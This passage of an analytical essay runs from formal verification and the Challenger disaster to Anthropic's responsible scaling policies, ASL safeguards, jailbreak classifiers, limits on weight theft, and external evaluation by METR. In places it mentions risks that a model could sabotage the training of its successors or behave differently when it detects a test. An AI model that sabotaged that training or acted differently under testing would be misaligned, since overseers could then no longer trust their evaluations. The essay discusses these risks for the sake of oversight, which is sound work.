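John Regehr's group at the University of Utah tested CompCert alongside ten other compilers. The group's tool, Csmith, writes random C programs, has several compilers translate each one, and runs the translated versions. If the results differ, at least one compiler is wrong. In three years the group reported 325 bugs and found some in every compiler. CompCert had six that silently produced wrong results, all in an early stage of translation that the proof did not cover. Another fault came from the formal description of the processor,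 which left out a limit on the size of a number in one kind of instruction. The next program in the chain caught the bad instructions. All the other compilers had bugs in their middle stages, but six processor-years of testing found none in CompCert's, which were verified.

Leroy responded by extending the proof to more of the unverified stage. Random tests of later versions found cases where the compiler stopped with an internal error, as one of its developers acknowledges in a comment under Regehr's *Trust, But Verify*. The theorem allows this because it applies only when the compiler finishes.

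In 2012 DARPA, the US military's research agency, started a programme to find out whether such methods could protect vehicles from hackers. The programme, *High Assurance Cyber Military Systems* (HACMS), aimed to build vehicles that work as specified and meet suitable safety and security requirements. The main test vehicles were a small quadcopter and Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a helicopter that can fly without a pilot. A report from the Air Force Research Laboratory (2017) describes how a team of professional attackers tested the vehicles before and after the engineers secured them. In the best-known trial, in 2015, the attackers began with control of one part of the helicopter's computer system and failed to reach the rest in the six weeks they were given.

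The engineers had not verified all of the helicopter's software. They put much of the old code into separate compartments on top of seL4, so that an attacker who took over one compartment could not get into the flight controls. Fisher, in *Formal Methods at Scale*, compares this "cyber-retrofit" to strengthening an old building against earthquakes. It is a sensible way to get value from a small proof, which covers the separation between compartments but not the code inside them. But the evidence that the whole vehicle was secure came from a test in which one team spent six weeks trying and failing to break in, and another team might have succeeded. Security against hackers also does not prevent other accidents, such as flying into a hill.

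The results least favorable to proof come from distributed systems, in which several computers must agree on a common record although messages between them can arrive late, twice or never. In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017) examined three verified systems, IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, and found 16 bugs, some of which crashed servers. Faria (2017), in a post to a safety engineers' mailing list titled *Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, quoted the study's finding that more than eight months of searching had turned up no bugs in the verified protocols, the rules by which the computers reach agreement. The faults lay in the specifications, the tools, and the thin layer of unverified code that connects the protocols to the operating system and the network.

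MIT's lecture notes *Study of correctness of verified systems* show how a specification can be too weak. Suppose a client asks a bank's server to withdraw £100, gets no reply and repeats the request. If the specification does not require the server to carry out each request at most once, a perfectly verified server may withdraw £200. In *A Polemical Overreach*, Lipton (2019) had mixed feelings about the 1979 paper but still asked who proves that the specification is correct. The bugs that Fonseca and colleagues found suggest that nobody does, and that people have to test specifications much as they test code.

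Jones (2017) objected in the same exchange that, to judge whether the absence of protocol bugs justifies the expense of proof, verified systems should be compared with systems that other methods have checked for the same money. De Millo and his co-authors had said much the same in 1979, and the question remains open for most software. The case for proof is strongest when a component is small, many other things depend on it and its requirements rarely change. Kernels and compilers meet all three conditions, but very few whole products do.

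### Choosing what can be undone

De Millo and his co-authors wanted programmers to learn from bridge and aircraft builders, who reach reliable designs by successive approximation, without expecting perfection. Two social scientists worked out when engineers can rely on that approach for a new technology.

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge described a dilemma. While a technology is new, people can easily change it but do not know what harm it will do. By the time they know, industries and habits have grown up around it, and changing it is slow and expensive. For example, the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer came into use around 1930, but chemists did not work out the danger until 1974, when refrigerators and spray cans all over the world contained them.

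Collingridge advised people to choose technologies whose faults show up quickly and cost little to correct. He did not think better forecasts would solve the problem. A country that is unsure how much electricity it will need should prefer power stations that are small and quick to build, since it can stop building them once it has enough. Collingridge wanted people to compare Wiener's two times while choosing a technology, before anything has gone wrong.

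In *Searching for Safety* (1988), Aaron Wildavsky distinguished anticipation, which means predicting and preventing dangers, from resilience, the capacity to cope with them once they appear. He thought governments overrated anticipation. Money spent guarding against many imagined dangers is not available for the one that occurs, and if nobody may try anything until it has been shown to be harmless, people can't discover things that would make them safer. His example was jogging, which raises the risk of a heart attack during the run but lowers it for the rest of the week. Someone who refused every risk would give up the larger benefit.

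Wildavsky accepted that anticipation is the better strategy for dangers that people can predict and know how to prevent. His argument for resilience also depends on someone surviving to recover, which is why he wanted many small, scattered trials. The argument does not cover a danger that kills everyone the first time it occurs.

Commercial aviation shows how well adaptive management can work. Investigators study every serious crash, and since 1976 American pilots have been able to report near misses in confidence, which gives the industry thousands of lessons for each fatal accident. Arnold Barnett of MIT has calculated that a passenger's risk of dying fell from about one in 350,000 boardings in 1968–77 to one in 13.7 million in 2018–22. Proof and fixed standards also contributed, since regulators certify each type of aircraft before it carries passengers. Aviation suits adaptive management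 because lessons arrive quickly and the rest of the industry can learn from each crash.

### Challenger

The space shuttle programme also had frequent feedback. *Challenger* broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing its crew of seven, because hot gas escaped through a joint in one of its booster rockets. Two rubber O-rings were supposed to seal the joint. The design assumed that hot gas would not damage them, but engineers found that it had eroded a ring on the second shuttle flight, in November 1981, which gave them more than four years to act before the accident.

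The engineers studied the damage and found that a ring could lose more material than this one had and still seal, so they judged the erosion acceptable. When later flights came back with more damage, they ran more tests and widened the range that counted as normal. In one case, gas had burned a third of the way through a ring, and officials took this to mean that they had a safety factor of three. Richard Feynman, a physicist on the presidential commission that investigated the accident, objected that the ring was not supposed to burn at all, so the damage was evidence that nobody understood the joint.

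In 1985 a ring in a similar joint failed completely, but its backup held. NASA's booster manager imposed a formal restriction on further launches, then waived it for every flight that followed. The manufacturer, Morton Thiokol, began work on a better joint while the shuttles kept flying with the old one.

On the evening before the launch, forecasters expected temperatures below freezing. Thiokol's engineers feared that cold rubber would seal too slowly, and recommended waiting until it was at least 53°F (12°C), the temperature of the coldest launch so far. NASA officials challenged this, partly because rings had also been damaged in warm weather. Thiokol's managers talked among themselves and withdrew the recommendation.

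The engineers had discussed the flights with damaged rings without comparing them to the flights without damage. Nobody made that comparison until the commission did, although the evidence was already in NASA's records. Three of the 20 flights at 66°F or above had heat damage to the rings, as did all four colder flights. If temperature had made no difference, the chance that the four coldest flights would all be among the seven damaged ones would have been about one in 300.

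The 24 shuttle flights before Challenger was lost were much weaker evidence of safety than they seemed. With 95 percent confidence, they rule out only a loss rate above about 12 percent per flight. NASA managers had cited a loss rate of one in 100,000 flights. By the time the programme ended, it had lost two shuttles in 135 flights.

The sociologist Diane Vaughan studied the records for years before publishing *The Challenger Launch Decision* in 1996. She found that managers had mostly followed the rules, held the required reviews and written down their reasons, although she had expected to find them breaking rules to keep to a schedule. In what she called the normalization of deviance, each decision to accept some damage became the standard for judging the next flight, so no single decision looked like a large step away from the original design. On her account, production pressure mattered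 mainly because it had shaped what everyone regarded as normal.

The Challenger disaster is a serious problem for anyone who hopes that small decisions will correct themselves. For four years the shuttle programme got feedback after every flight, and the crews survived its errors. NASA's engineers noticed the O-ring erosion, as Lindblom's defence of small steps requires, but each successful flight persuaded them that it was safe. A fixed rule might have helped, such as grounding the fleet after any erosion until someone outside the programme agreed to resume flights. Engineers did propose a temperature limit the evening before the launch, but by then they had to show that launching would be dangerous, whereas normally they had to show that it was safe.

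NASA redesigned the joint, and it did not cause another accident. But insulating foam had been breaking off the shuttle's fuel tank since the first flights, and because the shuttles kept returning safely, engineers came to treat it as a maintenance problem. In January 2003 a piece of foam struck the wing of *Columbia* during launch, and the shuttle broke up on its return, killing all seven people on board.

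## How do responsible scaling policies work, and why did Anthropic drop its fixed commitments?

Responsible scaling policies began as an attempt to have AI developers decide in advance which signs of danger would make them stop. NASA's managers, by contrast, decided how much O-ring damage they could accept when the next launch was already scheduled. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, worked out the idea in 2023 with Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, published the first such policy in September of that year and committed to pause if its safeguards fell behind its models. It withdrew that commitment in February 2026.

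### The 2023 design

Developers make models more capable largely by scaling, or training them with more computation, but they cannot reliably predict which abilities a larger model will have. Anthropic responded with if-then commitments. For example, if a model knew enough biology to help someone make dangerous weapons, the company was to introduce stricter safeguards against misuse of the model and theft of its weights, as Anthropic (2026) recalled when it announced version 3.0 of the policy. The weights are the numbers that training produces, and anyone who copies them can run the model without the developer's safeguards.

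Anthropic grouped the safeguards into AI Safety Levels, or ASLs, named after laboratory biosafety levels. ASL-2 covered the models of 2023, and ASL-3 was a stricter set for more capable ones. Anthropic described both in detail but left ASL-4 and above largely undefined, because it hoped to know more by the time it needed them. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, by the newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), quotes the first version's central promise that Anthropic would "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever its ability to scale exceeded its ability to comply with the safety procedures.

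Anthropic's testing schedule had a safety margin based on effective compute, which combines the amount of computation with how efficiently the developer uses it. Tests were supposed to show that a model was at least a factor of six in effective compute short of the threshold, and the company would test again whenever effective compute had grown by a factor of four. A model that passed one round therefore could not reach the threshold before the next.

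This was the closest thing in the policy to a formal guarantee, but it depended on measuring how far a model was from the threshold, which nobody could do. In its log of changes to the policy, Anthropic (2026) admitted that it had not designed its tests in one domain to establish the margin, and that its techniques could not predict the margin with confidence. It had also finished one round of tests three days late and, in others, had not used some basic methods for drawing out a model's full ability. Anthropic judged that these lapses posed minimal risk. In version 2.0, from October 2024, it dropped the fixed margin and the prespecified tests, and instead required an argument that each model was far enough from the thresholds.

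The commitment to pause always included an exception. METR's original proposal allowed a company to keep scaling if its rivals' scaling was unacceptably dangerous and it had tried every other way of stopping them, as long as it announced that its own scaling was no longer safe. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, a commentary from the research organisation GovAI, describe how Anthropic widened its version of this exception. The 2023 text covered only an "extreme emergency", such as a clearly bad actor scaling so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent. From 2024, Anthropic could lower its safeguards if any other developer had passed, or was about to pass, a threshold without equivalent protections. It would then have to acknowledge the overall danger and press the US government to regulate.

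Other companies soon wrote similar policies. Williams and Freund count 11 besides Anthropic's. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, in its April 2025 version, sets two thresholds for each danger the company tracks. A model with "high" capability could make existing routes to severe harm easier, and needs safeguards before release. A model with "critical" capability could open new routes, and needs safeguards during development. Google DeepMind, in the September 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, defines "critical capability levels" and runs tests meant to give warning before a model reaches them. Both companies also take rivals into account. OpenAI may adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, and Google DeepMind notes that measures against theft do much less good unless other developers adopt them too.

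### The activation of ASL-3

Anthropic activated its ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4. The threshold was whether a model could significantly help people with basic technical training make and use chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic had not established that Opus 4 could, but the model did too well on the tests for Anthropic to rule it out, as it had for earlier models. Under the policy, that was enough to require the safeguards. The burden of proof lay on whoever wanted to go ahead without them, whereas on the evening before the Challenger launch it lay on the engineers who wanted to delay.

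Anthropic had planned four layers of protection against misuse. The first is control over who gets access and on what terms. The second is a set of classifiers, AI models that read prompts and answers as they appear and block dangerous ones. The third is slower monitoring, in which a model that needs little compute scans conversations and passes anything suspicious to a stronger one. The fourth is a procedure for finding and quickly patching jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around the safeguards. Anthropic also limited how fast data could leave its secure systems, to make the model's weights harder to steal. At ten megabytes a second, for example, a thief would need about 28 hours to copy a terabyte. In Wiener's terms, this lengthens *h*, the time before the harm is irreparable.

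Karnofsky, who went to work on the policy at Anthropic full-time in January 2025, believes the company would not have built such strong filters without something like the policy. The work depended on teams with other priorities, who had to run the classifiers cheaply, deal with customers whose harmless requests were blocked, and get the cloud companies that also offer Claude to apply the same rules. A public requirement gave them a shared reason to cooperate. This is testimony from someone who helped run the policy, but it describes in some detail how a written rule changed what a company did.

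Eight days before the activation, Anthropic made the security standard easier to meet. Until then, the only insiders the standard did not cover were highly sophisticated ones working for a foreign state. Version 2.2 did not cover any sophisticated insiders. Anthropic reasoned that the main biological danger came from many people using an unguarded model, and that a universal jailbreak was more likely to cause this than theft by one of a few capable employees. That may well be right, but outsiders have little reason to treat a specification as fixed when a company edits it a week before having to meet it.

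Nine months later, Anthropic still could not tell how dangerous its models were in this respect. The models passed most of the quick tests, so Anthropic could no longer argue that the risk was low. But a model that answers questions about viruses well does not necessarily enable a novice to grow one, so passing was not strong evidence of high risk either. Anthropic supported an extensive laboratory trial, but the results were ambiguous. Such trials also take so long that more capable models are available before they end.

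For ASL-3 the uncertainty did little harm, because Anthropic could adopt the safeguards without confirming that a model needed them. It expected this to be harder at later levels, which would probably require security against the best state hackers. A study by the research institute RAND had found that SL5, the highest of its five security levels, was "currently not possible" and would probably require help from national security agencies.

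### Version 3

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) opened by calling the policy "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models that could cause catastrophe unless safeguards kept the risk acceptable. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, has no such sentence. Anthropic now separates what it plans to do whatever its rivals do from what it thinks every developer would have to do to keep the risk low. It has revised the text four times since. The current version, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), took effect on 8 July and has four thresholds.

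| What AI can do | What Anthropic plans to do | What it recommends for the whole industry |
|---|---|---|
| Help people with basic technical training to make known chemical or biological weapons | Keep its ASL-3 protections or better | A strong argument that neither users nor thieves of the weights will become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe |
| Replace the scarce experts needed to invent new weapons of this kind | Extend protections of ASL-3 strength to more uses and advise governments | The same argument, but covering well-funded teams, probably with security near RAND's fourth level |
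| Sabotage important work, such as the training of later models | Report on its models' abilities and tendencies and on how it monitors them | A strong argument that models will not carry out such sabotage |
| Automate research or dramatically speed it up, starting with AI research | Run ambitious security projects, log all critical AI development, examine its models' alignment and publish the findings | All these arguments to a higher standard, covering even the company's own chief executive |

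Anthropic writes that, on its own, it "cannot commit to following" the recommendations in the last column, but it promises to follow them in certain circumstances. If it has a "highly capable" model, one that crosses the research threshold, and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay development until it can make a strong argument that it has contained the risk. If every competitor with such a model can already make that argument, Anthropic will delay until its own precautions are as good. Under the old policy, as Williams and Freund point out, Anthropic started with strict requirements and could loosen them if rivals did not match them. It now starts with looser requirements and tightens them if rivals tighten theirs or fall far behind.

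Version 3 also introduced a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of goals that Anthropic calls ambitious but achievable. They are not hard commitments, but Anthropic reports whether it has met them. Anthropic (2026) recorded its first two successes in April, though neither goal was very demanding. One was to launch some unconventional security projects, which the company did by choosing two and starting work. The other was to write an internal report on data retention. A third goal was harder, and Anthropic was only moderately confident of meeting it. The company wanted an internal method that finds jailbreaks for its chemical and biological weapons filters at least as well as all the outsiders in its bug bounty programme, who earn rewards for finding them. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) gives a completion date of 6 October, almost three months early, after a comparison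 with bounties that ran from April to September.

The third novelty is the risk report, which Anthropic publishes every three to six months. It covers publicly released models and some that only staff use, and Anthropic must explain in it whether the benefits of continuing justify the risks. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August has a chapter on misalignment, which means that a model pursues goals its makers did not intend. Anthropic defends eight claims there, among them that the models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities and that severe misalignment of a kind nobody has noticed is very unlikely. The second of these rests on weaker claims, for instance that Anthropic's training of these particular models was "somewhat unlikely" to have produced such misalignment. The argument is structured like a proof, with premises and sub-premises, but people had to judge how likely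 each premise was.

The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether the assessment is adequate. If they rely heavily on the argument that rivals would create most of the risk anyway, they also need approval from the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body Anthropic set up to represent the public interest.

These looser rules are not always easy to follow either. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos, a model much more capable than its predecessors. *Anthropic did not publish a "risk discussion" of Mythos*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that the company probably broke a requirement to publish an analysis of the model's risks when it deployed the model publicly. According to the post, the lapse itself matters little, except as a sign of whether Anthropic can write a checklist and then follow it. Anthropic revised the rule in May.

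### Karnofsky's case for the change

Karnofsky led the work on version 3.0 and had argued for it since early 2025. He says he never expected scaling policies to make one company stop while others carried on. He wanted them to push companies into building safeguards, try out practices that governments could later require, and produce some agreement about the risks. He came to think the old policy had begun to work against all three aims.

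One problem was that unreachable goals don't motivate people. The jailbreak filters were difficult but possible, so teams organised themselves around a deadline. The next levels seemed to require Anthropic to protect its weights from state hackers, and the company's leaders thought its models might cross the relevant thresholds within two years. Karnofsky thought Anthropic could secure the weights in time only by pausing, potentially for years, or by prioritising security so heavily that the effect would be much the same. Staff could gamble on long shots, or make ordinary improvements and hope the thresholds were further off than they looked.

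Karnofsky also thought the policy put pressure on the people assessing risks. If they declared that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds, Anthropic would have to stop or slow down, so everyone had a reason to find that it had not. He does not believe that Anthropic made unreasonable judgments, but he says he felt the pressure.

An episode from February 2026 shows what he was worried about. One threshold, called AI R&D-4, covered models that could do all the work of an entry-level researcher at Anthropic. On 10 February, Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross it, but admitted that this required assessments "more subjective than we would like". It published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model anyway. Two weeks later, it abolished the threshold in version 3.0 of the policy. Karnofsky's side thought the threshold had stopped measuring anything useful. A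 critic could fairly reply that Anthropic removed it just as it was about to have consequences.

Karnofsky's third and most original argument is that, in practice, there is a wide gap between failing to show that a model's risk is low and being able to show that it is high. METR had assumed in its proposal that companies would at some point recognise their models as immediately dangerous and be able to convince others. Anthropic entered the gap with ASL-3 in May 2025 and was still in it nine months later. A company that pauses on entering the gap has no evidence that would persuade a government or a rival. Karnofsky expects that others would dismiss it as alarmist and that competitors would use the pause to attract its investors and recruits. Putting the burden of proof on the developer therefore works well for safeguards the developer can manage, but badly for a pause that might last for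 years.

All this rests on an argument about competition that Anthropic put at the front of the new policy. If careful developers stop and others go on, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace. Anthropic concedes that this situation has not yet arisen. Von Neumann made essentially the same case against banning technologies. Anthropic's argument also assumes that the world is safer with Anthropic near the front than without it, which the company has an interest in believing.

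### The objections

Hardly any critics wanted Anthropic to keep the old rule merely because it had promised to. Mowshowitz credits the company with announcing the change before it had to break the rule, and quotes Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, calling the old policy obviously unworkable. David Dalrymple, who had led ARIA's programme on proofs, sided with Anthropic. He thought voluntary slowdowns had made sense in 2024, when they might have led to an international agreement, but no longer did.

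The dispute is mostly about the harm done by breaking a promise. Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, had once told a sceptic that the conditions for a pause were "very clear" and that anyone who doubted it had not read the policy. Habryka says employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company to the mast, like Ulysses. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk at Cambridge, says Anthropic used these commitments to recruit people worried about safety and to argue for voluntary measures when governments were more open to regulation.

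Anthropic's defenders answer that the policy always allowed revisions and included a clause about competitors. But the 2024 clause applied only once another developer had passed a threshold or was about to, while version 3 allows Anthropic to pass it first. Drake Thomas, who works at Anthropic, acknowledges that the early text and many employees made the commitments sound much more ironclad than they turned out to be, and he regrets his own part in this. Karnofsky also holds Anthropic responsible for the impression. The critics are therefore largely right on this point.

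Mowshowitz's other main objection is that nothing now constrains Anthropic when safety becomes expensive. He calls what remains "only statements of intent", which can encourage a company to do what it already wants to do but will not hold it back. Karnofsky replies that the threat of a pause never gave the old policy much of its force. He says people worked hard on ASL-3 because their leaders had publicly declared the goal and would have been embarrassed to miss it, and that a roadmap can have the same effect. The jailbreak-finding project is some evidence for this. But ASL-3 and that project both cost the company relatively little, so neither shows whether fear of embarrassment would keep a company to its goals if that meant losing a lot of revenue. Karnofsky himself considers this an open question.

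Chris Painter of METR worried that without a threshold that sets off an alarm, danger may rise so gradually that nobody ever sees a reason to stop. Karnofsky's reply does not address this. The shuttle engineers accepted O-ring erosion in this way. Anthropic's risk reports have to describe how its precautions have changed since the previous report and how those changes affect the risk. This should help somewhat, but NASA's managers also wrote down their reasons for accepting the erosion.

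Williams and Freund are more concerned that other companies, many of which modelled their policies on Anthropic's, may take the change as permission to weaken their own commitments without adding risk reports or roadmaps. Karnofsky answers that a company with no real interest in safety would drop its commitments anyway once they became burdensome, so little is lost by admitting this early. He may be right, but this is a prediction about other companies' motives, and the only evidence he offers is his experience of the industry.

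Williams and Freund were rather negative about version 3 at first but became more positive. They saw three options for Anthropic. It could keep the promise and pause, which Anthropic thinks would leave it unable to do safety research. It could keep the promise and later use the exit clause, which would tempt it to argue that its contribution to the risk was small even when it was not. Or it could drop the promise, explain why and offer something else. They prefer the third option, though they note that Anthropic still sets its own goals and grades its own progress. They also think that a company that blames a collective problem should campaign harder for regulation.

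### Two decisions in November 2026

Anthropic soon reached the highest threshold in the new policy, the one for AI-accelerated research. It disclosed this on 10 November in an addition to its prospectus, as it prepared to sell shares to the public. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that the company based this conclusion on "what we expect from future models" and on its overall rate of progress, rather than on what it had observed in current models. On 9 November, it had stated that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not appear to meet the threshold, though it called that assessment uncertain.

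A company can meet this threshold in two ways. Its models might be able to replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, which Anthropic thinks is still some way off. Or it might observe or expect AI progress at twice the normal rate, where automation plausibly accounts for much of the increase and the trend seems likely to speed up further. Anthropic defines twice the rate as two years of normal progress in one. Suppose a normal year brings three times as much computation and a threefold gain in efficiency, which multiply to a ninefold gain in effective compute. Two such years bring a gain of

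9 × 9 = 81,

so a company moving at twice the rate would gain a factor of 81 in a single year. Making every researcher twice as productive would not necessarily be enough, because doubling the effort that goes into research does not generally double the speed of progress.

Nobody could have applied this definition mechanically. Anthropic had rewritten it in April and again in July, and described it as difficult to pin down. Its August risk report put the acceleration at less than a factor of two. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the models of mid-July posed little catastrophic risk but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Zinner reports that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from the figures in the unredacted report. If reaching 2 had triggered a mandatory pause, the company's future would have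 depended on a difference far smaller than the likely error in the estimate.

The word "expect" improves the definition in one way. Benchmarks show faster progress only after the research behind it has been done, so a company that waits for them will always react late. Letting expectations count shortens the time people need to react, which is *c* in Wiener's rule. But it also gives outsiders even less to check. Anthropic did not state which future models it had in mind or how much acceleration it expected from them.

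Under the old policy, as Karnofsky read it, such a finding would have required Anthropic to stop or slow down until it could keep its weights safe from state hackers. Version 3.4 calls instead for the plans in the last row of the table, several of which were already under way. Anthropic's promise to delay when it is clearly ahead probably did not apply, because American developers follow one another so closely. Anthropic told investors that it was still "evaluating the implications".

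This fits Karnofsky's prediction that people would assess risks more candidly once less depended on the answer. The company seems unlikely to have volunteered the same statement if the next step had been a pause of unknown length. But a company about to sell shares must by law tell investors about important risks, and that duty alone might have prompted the statement. Critics can also point out that if a company can easily admit to crossing a threshold, the threshold changes little.

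On 30 November Anthropic slowed down, although its policy did not require it to. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, its chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), argued that the most dangerous stretch of AI development calls for a slower pace, but that a full stop is neither feasible nor desirable. According to the key passage, which StanislavKrym (2026) reproduces in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, Anthropic had put off pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. It wanted the time to improve the security of the model's weights and the quality of its alignment, and no incident had prompted the decision. Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that the company had also paused the general release of new frontier models.

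In April Mowshowitz promised to admit publicly that he was wrong if Anthropic ever paused for an extended period and gave up something important by doing so. Anthropic's six-week delay is a modest test of that. Amodei calls the delay very substantial in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so it probably did set Anthropic back. It shows that a company can hold back without a rule that forces it to. However, Anthropic chose the standard, the timing and the length of the delay, and could have chosen otherwise without breaking any promise. Outsiders therefore could not have counted on the delay beforehand, as a fixed commitment was supposed to let them do.

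The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated how much extra time the delay gives everyone else before dangerous capabilities arrive. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, reports a median of two to three days and thinks this is slightly too low. The estimate is small because Anthropic's research continues while pretraining waits. It comes from a highly uncertain model of AI progress and does not measure the main benefit Amodei wanted from the delay, which was six weeks for the security team. The team gets that time however little the delay changes when dangerous capabilities arrive.

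Lifland was more impressed by a less prominent measure in the same essay. As an experiment, Anthropic will wait 14 days before it uses a new frontier model to help develop further ones. The group's model predicts that if Anthropic did this throughout the period in which AI takes over AI research, it would delay the full automation of that research by a median of about two weeks, and AI that can do nearly all office work by about four. Unlike the pretraining delay, which happens once, the waiting period would apply to every new model. Lifland would like it to be longer. With the 60 to 90 days that Amodei proposes as a legal requirement, the predicted delays are about two months for the automation of AI research and three and a half to five months for office work.

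## Can developers be trusted to judge their own systems?

In November 2026 Anthropic decided for itself how long to delay its next model. It had also set the threshold for AI-accelerated research, measured its models against it and chosen what would happen if they crossed it. A company in this position gains from going ahead, holds nearly all the evidence about the danger and can rewrite its rules when they become inconvenient. Amodei accepts part of this objection to self-regulation. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, quotes him as writing that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution". His reason is that one reckless company could endanger the public even if all the others were careful, but the objection applies to the careful companies too.

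### Dishonesty and honest error

A company that understates its risks may be lying or mistaken. If it is lying, somebody inside knows the truth, so it helps to show outsiders the original records, punish false statements and protect employees who speak up. These measures do little about an honest mistake, because nobody inside knows there is anything to reveal. To catch one, someone who does not share the company's hopes and assumptions has to look at the evidence. The shuttle managers had mostly deceived themselves, and the pressure that Karnofsky felt at Anthropic could have led its risk assessors to do the same.

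Anthropic's risk report of February 2026 seems to contain honest mistakes. The report argued that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. According to METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, Anthropic judged the model's abilities mainly from a survey of 16 employees. In its summary of the review, METR (2026) noted that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a negative one. METR also considered the sample too small and the answer options too coarse, and pointed out that AI might speed up research a great deal before automating it completely. METR agreed that the risk was very low, but only because of later evidence, including its own tests, and would probably have disagreed on Anthropic's evidence alone.

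One miscounted answer is too small an error to suggest deliberate deception. But the error supported the company's conclusion, and people tend to check results less carefully when the results are welcome.

A larger problem came to light in August. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, reports that the gap in filtering lasted 11 months and that Anthropic downgraded its own February verdict. Anthropic disclosed the gap itself, which suggests error rather than deceit. But the people who reached the February verdict were too favourable, even though they had better access to the facts than anyone outside the company.

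A reviewer can catch such errors only if they do not make the same ones. Suppose outsiders think there is a 10 percent chance that a model is highly dangerous, and the company would declare 95 percent of safe models safe but also half of dangerous ones. If the company declares this model safe, the chance of danger falls only to about 5.5 percent. Now add a reviewer who passes safe models as often as the company does and, working from independent evidence, misses one dangerous model in five. If the reviewer agrees that the model is safe, the chance falls to about 1.2 percent. But a reviewer who sees only what the company saw might miss nine in ten of the dangerous models the company missed, and their agreement would lower the chance only to 5.2 percent. Von Neumann's majority votes were also less reliable when the copies shared a fault.

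### METR's review of the August report

METR had much better evidence when it examined Anthropic's next report. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, describes what Anthropic shared between 12 August and 29 October. METR saw internal measurements from training and unreleased models' benchmark scores, and interviewed researchers about what the figures meant. Anthropic could decline individual requests, and METR did not ask to try the unreleased models itself. METR also read the private version of the August risk report. On 5 November it published a review of the report's section on automated research, alongside a broader study of how fast Anthropic's models were improving.

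METR found that Anthropic's public report understated how much AI was speeding up research, though it did not dispute that catastrophic risk was still low. In the public report, Anthropic described the speed-up as significant "but not yet by a factor of 2", its threshold. According to Brinsa, Anthropic put its central estimate just below two in the private version and considered that estimate more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR thought that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

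This case fits neither category well. The public statement agreed with Anthropic's central estimate, so it was not a lie. But Anthropic had written down its doubt and then published a firmer statement that left the doubt out. Outside review works well here, because a reviewer who has both versions only needs to compare them.

A note at the top of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, so readers cannot check it. Anthropic's stated aim was to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. METR could state its main conclusions freely and reveal where redactions mattered, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what they hid.

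Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. Brinsa quotes METR's view that readers had to rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal". A regulator could use a proof certificate to check a result without trusting whoever produced it. A redacted review still requires the public to trust METR instead of Anthropic, which is an improvement because METR does not profit from the models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts the redactions as a condition of getting the study at all, and suggests that Congress subpoena the full version. Legislators could then examine the evidence without giving it to Anthropic's competitors.

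### Evaluators inside the companies

Until recently, outsiders often tested only the finished model, shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives three reasons this is not enough. A model may do its worst damage while only the company's staff are using it, for example by interfering with the training of its successor. The risk also depends on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every use of the model. A model may also recognise that someone is testing it and behave differently. Apollo does this kind of work and stands to gain from more of it, but the first two points are hard to dispute.

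Anthropic went furthest in answering them. On 15 October, it announced that it was giving a METR team access similar to an employee's (Anthropic, *An update on independent evaluators*, 2026). The team's six members use the company's equipment, offices and internal tools (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*, 2026). METR publishes its findings. Anthropic can require it to remove certain sensitive information but cannot veto publication (Boero, *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, 2026). Anthropic also wants its evaluators to hold no shares in the company and not to depend on it financially. It works with two other evaluators, SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, on narrower terms.

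The new terms are a clear improvement on the old ones. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* for METR under an earlier agreement that let Anthropic redact any part of the review or stop its publication. Anthropic did neither, but the reviewers saw only the internal risk report and could not check it against the company's records. METR's study of research acceleration also began two months before the October announcement, so nobody knows yet how sparingly Anthropic will redact under the new terms.

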